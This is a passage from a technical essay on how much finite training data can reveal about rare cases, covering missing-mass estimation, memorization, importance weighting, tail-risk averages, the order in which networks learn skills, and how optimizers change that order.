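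The advantage largely vanished on less contrived data. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz tested IRM and other specialized methods on seven image collections, with the same tuning effort for each method. None beat average-loss training by more than about one percentage point. Both comparisons are several years old and used small models by current standards, so they are weak evidence about systems trained on data from thousands of sources. But they fit the theory fairly well, since invariance methods help when a few known environments expose a spurious feature, and most photograph collections don't come with environments chosen to do that.

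### What pooling throws away

Pooling data from different environments can destroy the information that these methods need. Suppose astronauts make up half of all photographs, and the shape of the figure agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The background agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in another of equal size, so it agrees 80% of the time in the pooled data. If shape and background are independent given the label, two environments in which the background agrees 80% of the time would give the same pooled distribution, even though the background is unstable in the first case and would pass every test of invariance in the second. Without environment labels, no algorithm can tell the two cases apart, however large the pool.

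A model trained to minimize average loss on this pool follows the background whenever it conflicts with the shape, because the background agrees with the label 80% of the time and the shape only 75%. In a new environment where the background agreed with the label only 10% of the time, the model would be right on 10% of photographs, while a model that followed the shape would still be right on 75%.

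Recording each example's environment preserves that information, but a model trained on average loss may not use it as intended. The model would learn to rely on the background with 90% confidence in one environment and 70% in the other, which is optimal in both but leaves its behaviour in a third undetermined. The agents in Richens and Everitt's theorem also receive a description of the shift, but they are forced to learn causes because they must do well under every kind of shift. Richens and Everitt suggest that training across many domains gives agents an incentive to learn a causal model, but they add that no agent can learn one that its training data don't identify.

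Pooling the training environments does no harm when a perfect predictor exists and the tolerance is zero, because zero average loss on the pooled distribution means zero loss in every environment. With a tolerance of 0.1%, a model that used only the background would meet the success condition if the background agreed with the label in 99.9% of the pooled photographs.

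## What can a finite sample show about rare disturbances?

The model that relies on the background fails on the one photograph in a thousand where the background is misleading. A developer who checks 10,000 photographs will see about ten of these, enough to notice the problem. If misleading photographs were much rarer, the sample might contain none.

Each independent draw misses a disturbance of probability p with probability 1 − p, so a sample of n cases misses it entirely with probability

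(1 − p)^n,

which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. A disturbance of probability 1 in 10 million is therefore absent from a million samples about 90% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing it even once, a developer needs about 3/p samples, or 30 million.

### A clean record

Suppose a system goes through n trials without failing. If its true failure rate were f, this would happen with probability (1 − f)^n, which drops below 5% once f exceeds about 3/n. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. After a million trials without a failure, the limit is about 3 in a million, so the evidence is still compatible with about 300 failures in 100 million uses.

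The trials must come from the distribution that the system will encounter in use. They must also not have been used to adjust the system, because a system can pass all its training cases by storing the answers.

If the overall failure rate is at most 3/n, the pointwise bound limits the failure rate on a single disturbance of probability p to 3/(np), which is no constraint if p is 3/n or less. Showing that a system fails at most 1% of the time on a disturbance of probability 1 in 10 million would take 3 billion clean trials drawn at random. If the developer can produce the disturbance on purpose, 300 clean trials are enough, but this only works for disturbances that someone has thought of.

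### Estimating what the sample missed

Suppose that a regulator meets familiar disturbances 90% of the time, and that the other 10% consists of a million rare disturbances with a probability of 1 in 10 million each. A sample of a million cases contains about 95,000 of the rare disturbances and misses about 905,000. The missed disturbances will together make up about 9% of the regulator's future cases. A distribution like this has a long tail, meaning many cases that are each rare but common together.

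The missing mass is the total probability of the cases that a sample missed, here about 9%. The standard way to estimate it is the Good–Turing estimate, which is the fraction of the sample made up of cases that occur exactly once. This method goes back to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s (*Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*, 2023).

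To see why it works, take one case out of the sample and ask whether it appears among the rest. It is new to the rest exactly when it occurs once, so averaging over all the cases gives the fraction that occur once. In the example, about 90,500 rare disturbances occur exactly once in the million samples, and the estimate is 9.05%. (Strictly, the procedure estimates the missing mass for a sample of n − 1 cases, but this bias shrinks as 1/n.)

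The estimate needs no list of possible disturbances and no assumption about their probabilities. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean-square error between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n, which for a million samples means a typical error of at most 0.0008. That is small enough to distinguish a missing mass of 9% from one of 8%, but it can be large relative to a very small missing mass. Suppose all disturbances are common except one, which has probability 0.5/n. The sample misses it 61% of the time, and the estimate is then zero because no disturbance occurs exactly once, although the true missing mass is 0.5/n. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator gets the ratio of estimated to true missing mass right for every distribution, even with unlimited data.

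Unlike the 3/n rule, the missing mass can bound a system's average loss from its performance on the training sample itself. If losses never exceed 1 and the system has zero loss on every case it has seen, its average loss is at most the missing mass, even if it only stored the answers. In the example, its average loss is therefore at most 9%.

Real disturbances, such as gusts of wind, rarely repeat exactly, so every case in a sample might occur only once. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) therefore counts a new case as missed only if no sampled case lies within a chosen distance of it. The estimate then becomes the fraction of sampled cases with no other sampled case within that distance.

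The same quantity appears in research on why language models state falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) considers facts that cannot be inferred from other facts. It shows that a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training data must invent such facts at a rate of at least about the Good–Turing estimate, which is the fraction of facts that appear only once in training. This lower limit cannot be raised much, because a simple algorithm that memorizes the training facts and sometimes generates random unseen ones comes close to it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the estimate to models that may decline to answer, and *Innovation* (2026) uses the missing mass of a training corpus to analyze the hallucination rate.

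### Why cases seen once matter

Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner may have to store answers that appeared only once in its data to get close to the best possible average accuracy, even though such cases could be freak events. This is a necessity theorem with an average-case condition, although its conclusion is about what a learning algorithm does with its data.

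In the basic version, there are N kinds of case, and each has a label that the learner often can't predict without having seen an example. The learner doesn't know how common each kind is. It knows at most a list of possible frequencies, from which chance assigns one to each kind. (The frequencies are then rescaled to add up to 1.) After n samples, consider a kind that has occurred exactly once. Averaging over all the frequencies α that it might have, its expected frequency is

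τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

The factor α(1 − α)^(n−1) in the denominator is proportional to the chance of seeing a kind of frequency α exactly once, and the numerator has an extra factor of α. If the learner mislabels a kind that occurred once, it will be wrong whenever that kind comes up again, which adds τ₁ to its expected error. Summing these contributions gives the theorem that the learner's average error is at least the lowest achievable error plus τ₁ times the expected number of once-seen examples that it mislabels.

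Suppose that a learner sees 1,000 samples. Half of the total probability belongs to 500 kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and half to 500,000 kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in a million. (This is Feldman's example with a number filled in.) About 184 kinds from the first group and 500 from the second will appear exactly once. Fitting the 500 barely reduces the average error, since together they account for only 0.05% of future cases. The 184 account for 18.4%, so with two possible labels, guessing on them adds about 9 percentage points to the average error. The learner can't tell which group a kind seen only once belongs to, so it has to fit all 684 to get the benefit of fitting the 184.

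The error added by not fitting examples seen only once depends on how much of the tail has a frequency near 1/n. Feldman's main numerical example uses a Zipf distribution, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i, with 50,000 kinds and n = 50,000 samples. About 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind, and each of these that the learner doesn't fit adds at least 0.47/n to its average error. A learner that guesses among ten labels on all of them has an average error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of roughly 15%. To stay within 1 point of the optimum, a learner can get at most about 1,060 of these roughly 8,500 examples wrong, so it must fit about seven eighths of them.

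But if every kind has a frequency either much higher or much lower than 1/n, ignoring the cases seen once adds negligible error. Such cases could make up half of the sample, and ignoring them all might still add no more than 1/n to the error. A long tail therefore doesn't by itself force a learner to fit what it has seen once.

Feldman extends the result to data with wrong labels and to data that never repeat. When some labels are wrong, fitting a label seen only once is still optimal if that label is more likely to be right than any other, so the learner fits some mistakes too. For data that never repeat, such as photographs, Feldman groups examples into subpopulations, such as one species of bird seen from behind. The result holds to the extent that fitting one example also improves predictions on the rest of its subpopulation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular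 Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that it is unclear how far theoretical settings of this type carry over to more typical datasets.

### What networks memorize

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on image classifiers. They measured memorization of a training example by how much more likely a network is to label it correctly when trained with it than without it. Measuring this one example at a time would take millions of training runs, so they trained 2,000 to 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of each dataset. For every example, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it.

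On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, about 32% of the training examples had a memorization score of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by 2.6. In CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang found 888 test images, or 8.9% of the test set, whose correct labelling depended strongly on at least one memorized training example. Of these, 774 depended on only one. Removing the influential training examples lowered accuracy on these test images from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy.

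The strongest of these links result partly from how people collected the data, since they almost always connect near-duplicates or photographs from the same set. But more than 80% of the links were weaker, and most of those joined similar-looking images from different sets. On the much easier MNIST digits, only 33 test images depended on a memorized example in this way.

More recent experiments intervene on memorization directly. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, 2026) gave every training image an arbitrary extra label and trained an additional output layer to predict it. Since the extra labels have no pattern, this layer can succeed only if the network's internal features identify individual images. It reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. They then penalized the network for features that made these predictions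 possible.

The penalty raised test accuracy on the full ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, and on reduced versions of ImageNet it helped only when a large fraction of the data remained. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, the network trained with the penalty could no longer correctly predict the classes with few training examples. Becker and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushes a network towards features shared by a whole class when data is plentiful, but that the features shared within a small sample are often accidental.

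The ImageNet result is weaker evidence against memorization than it looks, because the penalty on the last layer moved some of the memorization to earlier layers. Penalizing every layer reduced memorization throughout the network but didn't improve test accuracy.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare features it memorized separately, and so handle combinations that never occurred in training. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) studies private training, which formally limits how much any one example can affect the result. It defines the tail by how atypical an example is rather than by how often its kind occurs, and concludes that such examples are highly sensitive to private training because networks recognize them by memorizing their peculiarities.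 Feldman cites earlier measurements in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on a harder set of digit images.

### Giving rare cases more weight

The pointwise bound is tighter for cases with more weight, so a developer can choose an average that gives more weight to rare disturbances. Suppose a drone's main sensor fails on one flight in a million, and its developer chooses a success condition that gives sensor failures a weight of 1%. A weighted loss of at most 0.001 then limits the loss on flights with a sensor failure to 0.1, and a necessity theorem that requires success on those flights could start from the weighted average.

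But the developer's data come from ordinary flights. Let p(x) be the natural probability of case x and q(x) its chosen weight. Importance weighting multiplies the loss ℓ(x) on each sampled case by w(x) = q(x)/p(x). The expected value of the result is the sum of p(x)·(q(x)/p(x))·ℓ(x), which equals the sum of q(x)ℓ(x), the weighted loss that the developer wants. This works only if p(x) is positive wherever q(x) is, so weighting can't make up for cases that have no chance of occurring in ordinary flights.

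The method is right on average but can be very noisy. The mean square of w(x)ℓ(x) under natural sampling is the sum of p(x)·(q(x)/p(x))²·ℓ(x)², so the estimate from n samples has variance

(Σ q(x)²ℓ(x)²/p(x) − μ²)/n,

where μ is the true weighted loss. The division by p(x) makes the variance large whenever the developer gives substantial weight to something that seldom happens.

In the drone example, a sensor failure has a weight w of 10,000. Suppose the drone always crashes when its sensor fails, with a loss of 1, and never crashes otherwise. The true weighted loss is 0.01. An estimate from a million flights has a standard deviation of 0.01, as large as the true value. If the sample contains no sensor failure, which happens 37% of the time, the estimate is zero and the drone looks perfect. Raising the weight to 100,000 would not change this estimate, because every loss in the sample is zero.

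More generally, if all the loss comes from one case of small probability p, the estimate's standard deviation divided by the true value is about 1/√(np). The weight cancels out, so the precision depends only on np, the expected number of times the case occurs in the sample. For an error of 10%, the case has to occur about 100 times, which here takes 100 million flights. If the developer can run a simulator in which the sensor fails 1% of the time, about 10,000 flights are enough, but the simulated failures must resemble the real ones.

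### Averaging over the worst cases

A developer may not know which cases deserve extra weight. Conditional value-at-risk, which Kassarian and colleagues minimized in control design, doesn't require choosing weights in advance, because it averages the loss over the worst fraction α of cases. It equals the largest average obtainable by reweighting the cases with no weight above 1/α. If this tail average is at most ε, a case of probability p therefore has a loss of at most αε/p when p is below α, and at most ε otherwise. This limit is tighter by a factor of up to 1/α than the ε/p limit from an ordinary average of at most ε.

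The cost grows by a similar factor, because only about αn of n samples fall in the worst fraction. If a system has no failures in n trials, the 3/n rule limits its tail average to 3/(αn). For losses between 0 and 1 that aren't all zero, a bound by Brown, which *Simplification of Risk Averse POMDPs with Performance Guarantees* (2024) quotes, limits how far the estimated tail average can fall below the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

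√(5 ln(3/δ)/(αn)).

The table uses both to calculate how many samples are needed to estimate a tail average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The second column shows what a tail average of 0.01 implies for a disturbance of probability 0.001.

| Worst fraction α | Largest possible loss on the disturbance | Samples needed if the system never fails | Samples needed under Brown's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
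| 10% | 1 | 3,000 | 2 million |
| 1% | 0.1 | 30,000 | 20 million |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 300,000 | 205 million |

Applying 3/(np) directly to the sample sizes in the third column gives the limits in the second. A smaller α strengthens the success condition, but all the extra information about the disturbance comes from the extra samples.

Optimizing a tail average, the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, also needs more samples than optimizing an ordinary average. In the analysis of *A Stochastic Primal-Dual Method for Optimization with Conditional Value at Risk Constraints* (2019), the number grows as 1/α². *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) reduced the growth to 1/α for convex losses and proved that no method can do better in the worst case. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with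 a Generative Model* (2025) finds the same 1/α factor in reinforcement learning when the average is over the worst fraction of whole runs. Since 1/α grows without limit as α shrinks, no finite sample is enough to reach the worst-case condition by shrinking α.

### Does reweighting change what a network learns?

Even if the rare cases are in the sample, weighting them may have little effect on a large network. A model too simple to fit all its data has to make errors somewhere, and the weighting influences where. An over-parameterized network has more than enough parameters to fit every training example. If its loss is zero on every example, its weighted loss is zero however the examples are weighted.

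Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but after enough training the effect disappeared for most of the ratios. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models gave the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure is for majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the randomness. A language model they also trained to recognize paraphrases behaved similarly, but with the most extreme weightings it took over 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas developers typically stop after three or four.

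The usual loss function explains why the effect fades. For an example that a network labels correctly with confidence, the loss is about e^(−m), where the margin m measures that confidence. A weight of 256 multiplies the loss by 256, which is equivalent to subtracting ln 256, or about 5.5, from the margin. This matters a lot when margins are around 10, but a network that already fits everything can keep lowering its loss by increasing all its margins, and 5.5 is negligible once they reach 1,000. For linear models, earlier theory had shown that training tends towards the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, and that boundary depends only on where the examples lie.

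If this account is right, weights should keep some influence when something stops the margins from growing. Byrd and Lipton found this with L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, but not with dropout, which switches off random units during training and doesn't penalize large parameters. The size of the effect then depends on the strength of the penalty, so the weights no longer have the effect the developer intended. A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that L2 regularization restored some of the effect for balanced classes, but not for imbalanced classes, where people most often use weights.

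Later theoretical work clarified when weights help. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, used margins to explain why the effect of the weights fades. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that, when training stops after a finite number of steps, the benefit depends on how the weights affect the margin and how well they balance the training and target distributions. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) summarizes results showing that weighting common losses can speed up learning on imbalanced data without changing the final model, while a loss function that alters the margins directly can change the final model.

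*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studied re-weighting on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 training examples each and two with 10. With re-weighting, the network was learning all four at a similar rate by about step 70, while without it the network began to tell the two rare digits apart only at about step 183. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, both kinds of training reach the same final result.

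Changing which examples are in the training set has a more lasting effect than weighting them in the loss. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the trained networks assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss didn't correct this. Repeating a rare example 100 times has the same effect on the loss as giving it a weight of 100, so copies probably wouldn't help either. New examples of the rare class can move the decision boundary.

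## Are common skills learned before rare ones?

Without re-weighting, Zhao and Thrampoulidis's network learned the rare digits slowly. Networks trained by gradient methods tend to learn rare skills late, and a short calculation shows how late.

Suppose a network has to learn several skills, each of which depends on its own parameters θ_k. Skill k comes up in a fraction p_k of cases and has loss ℓ(θ_k), so the average loss is

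L = Σ p_k ℓ(θ_k).

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the parameters of skill k follow

dθ_k/dt = −p_k ℓ′(θ_k).

A skill's frequency only multiplies the speed at which it is learned. If a skill that comes up in every case takes time T to learn, an equally hard skill with frequency p_k takes T/p_k. Skills with frequencies 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 therefore take times in the ratio 1 to 10 to 90.

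This delay leaves most of the remaining error in the rare cases. Let s be the network's level of skill, from 0 to 1, and let the loss be (1 − s)². The shortfall 1 − s then shrinks as e^(−2pt). At t = 10, the loss is practically zero on the most common skill, 0.03 on the next and still 0.67 on the rarest. The average loss ε is 0.009, so the pointwise bound ε/p allows a loss of up to 0.92 on the rarest skill. The loss that gradient training leaves on that skill is almost three quarters of this maximum.

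### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended this reasoning to an unlimited number of skills. They assumed that knowledge comes in discrete units, or "quanta", which a network either has or lacks, and that networks learn the most useful units first. They also assumed that the frequency of the k-th most common unit is proportional to k^−(α+1), for some positive α. The loss then falls as a power of the amount of data:

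1. After the network has learned n units, its remaining loss is proportional to the total frequency of the others. The sum of k^−(α+1) over all k above n is approximately n^−α/α.
2. Suppose that learning a unit takes τ examples of it. A data set of D examples contains about Dp_k examples of unit k, so the last unit learned has Dp_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to n^−(α+1), n is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)).
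3. Substituting this into step 1 gives a remaining loss proportional to D^−α/(α+1).

The remaining loss falls with the same exponent in training steps if learning time is proportional to 1/p_k, as it is under gradient flow. With α = 1, for example, 100 times as much data lets the network learn 10 times as many units, cuts the remaining loss to a tenth and reaches units 100 times as rare. If network size is the limit instead, and every unit needs the same number of parameters, the remaining loss falls as N^−α, where N is the number of parameters.

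Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 artificial tasks. In each task, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. The most common task came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest (α was 0.4). The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, and the networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. Because the drops came at different times, the average loss fell smoothly and roughly followed the predicted power law.

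The evidence from language models was weaker. In the Pythia family of models, the loss fell with size at an exponent of 0.083, which implies that skill frequencies fall as the −1.083 power of rank. To check this, the researchers sorted 10,000 correct next-word predictions into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This check measures how often skills come up but doesn't show when the model learned them. Most individual predictions also improved gradually as models grew, and Michaud and colleagues said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything is discrete.

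### Proofs for simpler networks

Sudden learning doesn't require discrete units. Suppose a skill's strength s is the product of two parameters that start at the same small value. With a loss of (1 − s)²/2, gradient flow gives

ds/dt = 2ps(1 − s).

Each parameter's gradient is proportional to the other parameter, so progress is slow when s is close to 0 and the learning curve is S-shaped. The time to reach s = 0.5 is still proportional to 1/p. It depends only weakly on the starting point, since reducing the initial s from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubles the time. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) applies a similar model to the parity tasks. With one parameter fitted to the first skill, the model predicts when a two-layer network will learn the later ones.

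*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a class of two-layer networks trained on a stream of random examples. The target is a sum of many functions, each depending on one direction in the input. Every function contributes to the target on every input, so the functions differ in strength, not frequency. If the k-th function's strength is proportional to k^−β, the network makes almost no progress on it until roughly time k^β, then learns it abruptly. The total loss again follows a smooth power law.

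Luck matters more in this setting because the learning time also depends on how closely some neuron happens to point in the right direction at the start. The time falls at least as fast as the square of that alignment rises. A direction half as strong as another can be learned first if its best neuron starts more than 1.41 times as well aligned. Because the k^β rule holds up to logarithmic factors, luck can reorder directions of similar strength but is unlikely to reorder very unequal ones.

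All these results concern limited training time. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) explains that when time isn't the limit, the solvable model learns a skill if and only if the data contain at least one example of it and the network has room for it. How common a skill is then affects only the chance that the data include it.

### Frequency in language models

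Kandpal et al., in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a factual question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the researchers found evidence that the relationship was causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but they estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions about them competently.

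Rarity can also matter within a skill that a model already has. McCoy and co-authors, in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), gave models tasks with a fixed rule, such as moving misplaced articles back into place in a sentence. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 applied the same rule more accurately when the correct output was a likely piece of text. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. The effect was smaller but still present in OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy on a similar cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

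Recent models still do better on common facts than on obscure ones. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a company preprint, Li (2026) tested 93 models with published weights on questions from seven tiers of obscurity. Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Li proposes that each model doesn't store facts below a certain frequency, and that this cutoff is lower for larger models. This is close to the quantization model with network size as the limit.

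Models store some facts that they fail to recall when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as stored if a model can reproduce it when given the preceding text from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts tested, but without extra reasoning they failed to answer questions about 25–33% of them. The gap between popular and obscure facts was only a few percentage points for storage, but often more than 25 for recall. Extra reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models couldn't recall directly. These results needn't conflict with Li's, because his hardest questions concern much more obscure facts, such as the work of researchers with 10 to 50 citations.

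The effect of popularity also varies by model. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared what models could state about entities of low, medium and high popularity. GPT-5.4 covered 34% of the known facts about the least popular entities and 47% for the most popular, but the share of its statements that were correct fell from 69% to 62%. For DeepSeek V3.2, both coverage and correctness rose with popularity. Llama 4 Scout covered about 9% of the known facts at every level.

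*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, in models whose training data are public, accuracy rises with both the frequency of the entity and the frequency of the name used for it. A model may therefore correctly answer a question that uses a person's common name but fail when the question uses a rare name for the same person.

### Difficulty and shared structure

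These studies test finished models, so they don't show the order in which the models learned skills. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of ten models from four families. The models first reached 80% accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first and multi-step arithmetic came late. The agreement largely disappeared when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score.

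Frequency alone would not explain such an order. In 76 comparisons between a task that combined two simpler ones and those simpler tasks, the combined task was learned no earlier than either part in 54, before only one part in 19, and before both in three. A network that has separately learned to translate a word and to put a word in capitals has less left to learn when it has to do both.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, put difficulty into the formula. Their approximate learning time is

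T_k ∝ κ_k / p_k,

where p_k is the fraction of cases that need the computation, and κ_k measures how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do. If a skill of frequency 0.09 is 20 times as hard as one of frequency 0.01, their times are 222 and 100, so the rarer skill comes first. The value of κ can also fall during training. Computing the eighth power of a number is hard to learn directly, but easy for a network that can already square numbers, because it only has to square three times.

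For 64 parity tasks of equal difficulty, Minniti and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.80 between a task's frequency and its learning time. They then built tasks in which a "child" computation could reuse the result of a "parent". When the child appeared 1.1 times as often as the parent, networks learned the parent first. When it appeared five times as often, they learned most of the children first, and the loss curves suggested that they computed these directly instead of building on the parent. Although the target functions were the same, the mix of data changed the order of learning and probably the networks' internal structure.

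The average also improves more slowly when rarer units are harder to learn. If the k-th unit needs a number of examples proportional to k^δ, the exponent for data becomes −α/(1 + α + δ). With α = δ = 1, 100 times as much data cuts the remaining loss by a factor of 4.6 instead of 10.

Skills can also interfere with each other. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated networks with fewer parameters than skills, so the skills had to share parameters. Some skills never improved, and others became worse than guessing because learning a common skill moved the shared parameters in the wrong direction for them. More training doesn't necessarily improve a rare skill that shares parameters with a common one.

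### Optimizers that shorten the delay

The 1/p rule assumes that each step is proportional to the gradient. Most language model developers use optimizers that adjust step sizes, such as Adam, which divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. Sign descent is a simpler version that uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount.

If each skill has its own parameters, its frequency changes the size of the gradient but not the sign, so sign descent learns equally hard skills at the same speed. But if every skill depends on all the parameters, the most common unlearned skill determines most of the signs, and rarer skills are learned later. *Physics of Skill Learning* describes this as a competition for a fixed amount of progress per step, which skills share in proportion to their frequency times their remaining shortfall. The table applies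 this rule to the three skills from the first example, assuming no progress is wasted. It shows how long each skill takes to lose 99% of its shortfall, relative to the most common skill.

| Frequency | Gradient descent | Sign descent, separate parameters | Sign descent, shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.09 | 10 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 1 | 2.1 |

In the same paper, a two-layer network trained with Adam on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other, took only about twice as long to learn the rarer task as the common one.

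Shorter delays also change the scaling law. If the n-th skill takes n times as long to learn as the first, the remaining loss falls with the number of steps at an exponent of α, the same as for parameters, instead of α/(α + 1). The original fit for DeepMind's Chinchilla language models gave exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. The quantization model would predict 0.25 for data, close to that fit, but a later fit to the same results gave 0.37, closer to the prediction of equal exponents. In experiments on 500 parity tasks, the exponents for the best settings of Adam fell between the two predictions.

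Words provide a direct test, because a few are very common and most are rare. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, found that gradient descent reduces the loss on infrequent words more slowly than on frequent ones, and that this gap is smaller with Adam and sign-based methods. They reproduced the effect in image classifiers and linear models, and proved it for a linear model in continuous time. However, *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) shows that, in a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one, sign descent handles a large vocabulary better than gradient descent if word frequencies fall no faster than 1/rank, but worse if they fall faster.

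Muon, a newer optimizer, evens out the size of the update across the directions of a weight matrix. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), all the optimizers soon reached near-perfect accuracy on common classes, but gradient descent did poorly on rare ones. Adam did better on these, and Muon did better still. A simulation in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) also found that Muon learned common and rare items more evenly than gradient descent. In these experiments, the better optimizers narrowed the gap between common and rare items but still did not learn the rare ones first.

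### Choosing the data

Developers can also change how often each skill appears in training. If they sample the three skills equally often, each has a frequency of one third, and gradient flow learns all of them in time 3T. With the natural frequencies, the most common skill takes 1.1T and the rarest takes 100T. Equal sampling slows the most common skill by a factor of 2.7 and speeds up the rarest by a factor of 33. It requires enough distinct examples of the rare skill, and someone has to know that the skill exists.

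A curriculum can also use dependencies between skills. Skill-It, a method proposed by Chen and co-authors in 2023, estimates whether training on one skill reduces the data needed for another, then chooses the training mixture from those estimates. In the formula above, training on the first skill lowers κ instead of raising p.

A developer who knows the right procedure can supply part of it to a model directly. Minniti and colleagues trained a small language model on 300 numbers to turn digits into English number names. Few of the numbers had gaps of zeros, as in 3002, and the model made its largest errors on these. The researchers built a second network around a program for the task, and trained another model to match that network's internal signals as well as the correct answers. This model was 89% accurate on numbers with gaps of zeros, compared with 62% for a model of the same size trained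 only on the answers.

### What a run reaches before it stops

An internal model may have many parts, such as an oscillator for each frequency that a regulator must cancel. If these parts are separate and equally hard to learn, gradient training for time t learns those needed in more than roughly a fraction T/t of examples, where T is the time needed to learn a part that every example uses. Doubling the training time reaches parts that are half as common. Training can therefore end with a low average loss and a model that covers only the common disturbances.

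However, learning time depends on how often a computation is needed, and a rare case may need a common computation. Suppose a cruise control meets constant slopes on half of its trips, with 1,000 different slopes that each have probability 0.0005. If a fixed response to one slope has difficulty 1, it takes time 1/0.0005 = 2,000 to learn. An integrator works for all the slopes, so even if it is 100 times as hard, it takes only 100/0.5 = 200. Training should therefore reach the integrator first, and it will then handle slopes that the car has never encountered.

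A very common case can delay the general solution. Suppose instead that one slope accounts for 45% of trips and the other 999 share 5%. Training now learns the fixed response to the common slope almost immediately, in time 2.2. Trips on that slope then have little loss left, so they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Only the 5% of trips on the other slopes still push training toward the integrator, which now takes about 100/0.05 = 2,000 to learn. A run that stops at time 1,000 would contain an integrator in the first case but not in the second, even though the car meets constant slopes equally often in both.

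## Can training on average loss produce a mechanism that is right on every input?

A cruise control that learns an integrator from a limited set of slopes also handles slopes it wasn't trained on. Arithmetic allows a stricter test of whether low average loss can produce a fully general mechanism, because each input has one right answer and researchers can check every input for small problems.

### When a small average error must be zero

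Suppose a system always gives the same answer to the same input, and each answer is either right or wrong. If it gets one input wrong, its error rate is at least the probability of that input. So if its error rate is below the probability of the rarest input, it is right on every input. This is the pointwise bound ε/p for a loss that can only be 0 or 1.

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. If all pairs are equally likely, a single wrong answer gives an error rate of 1 in 12,769, or about 0.008%, so any lower rate means every answer is right.

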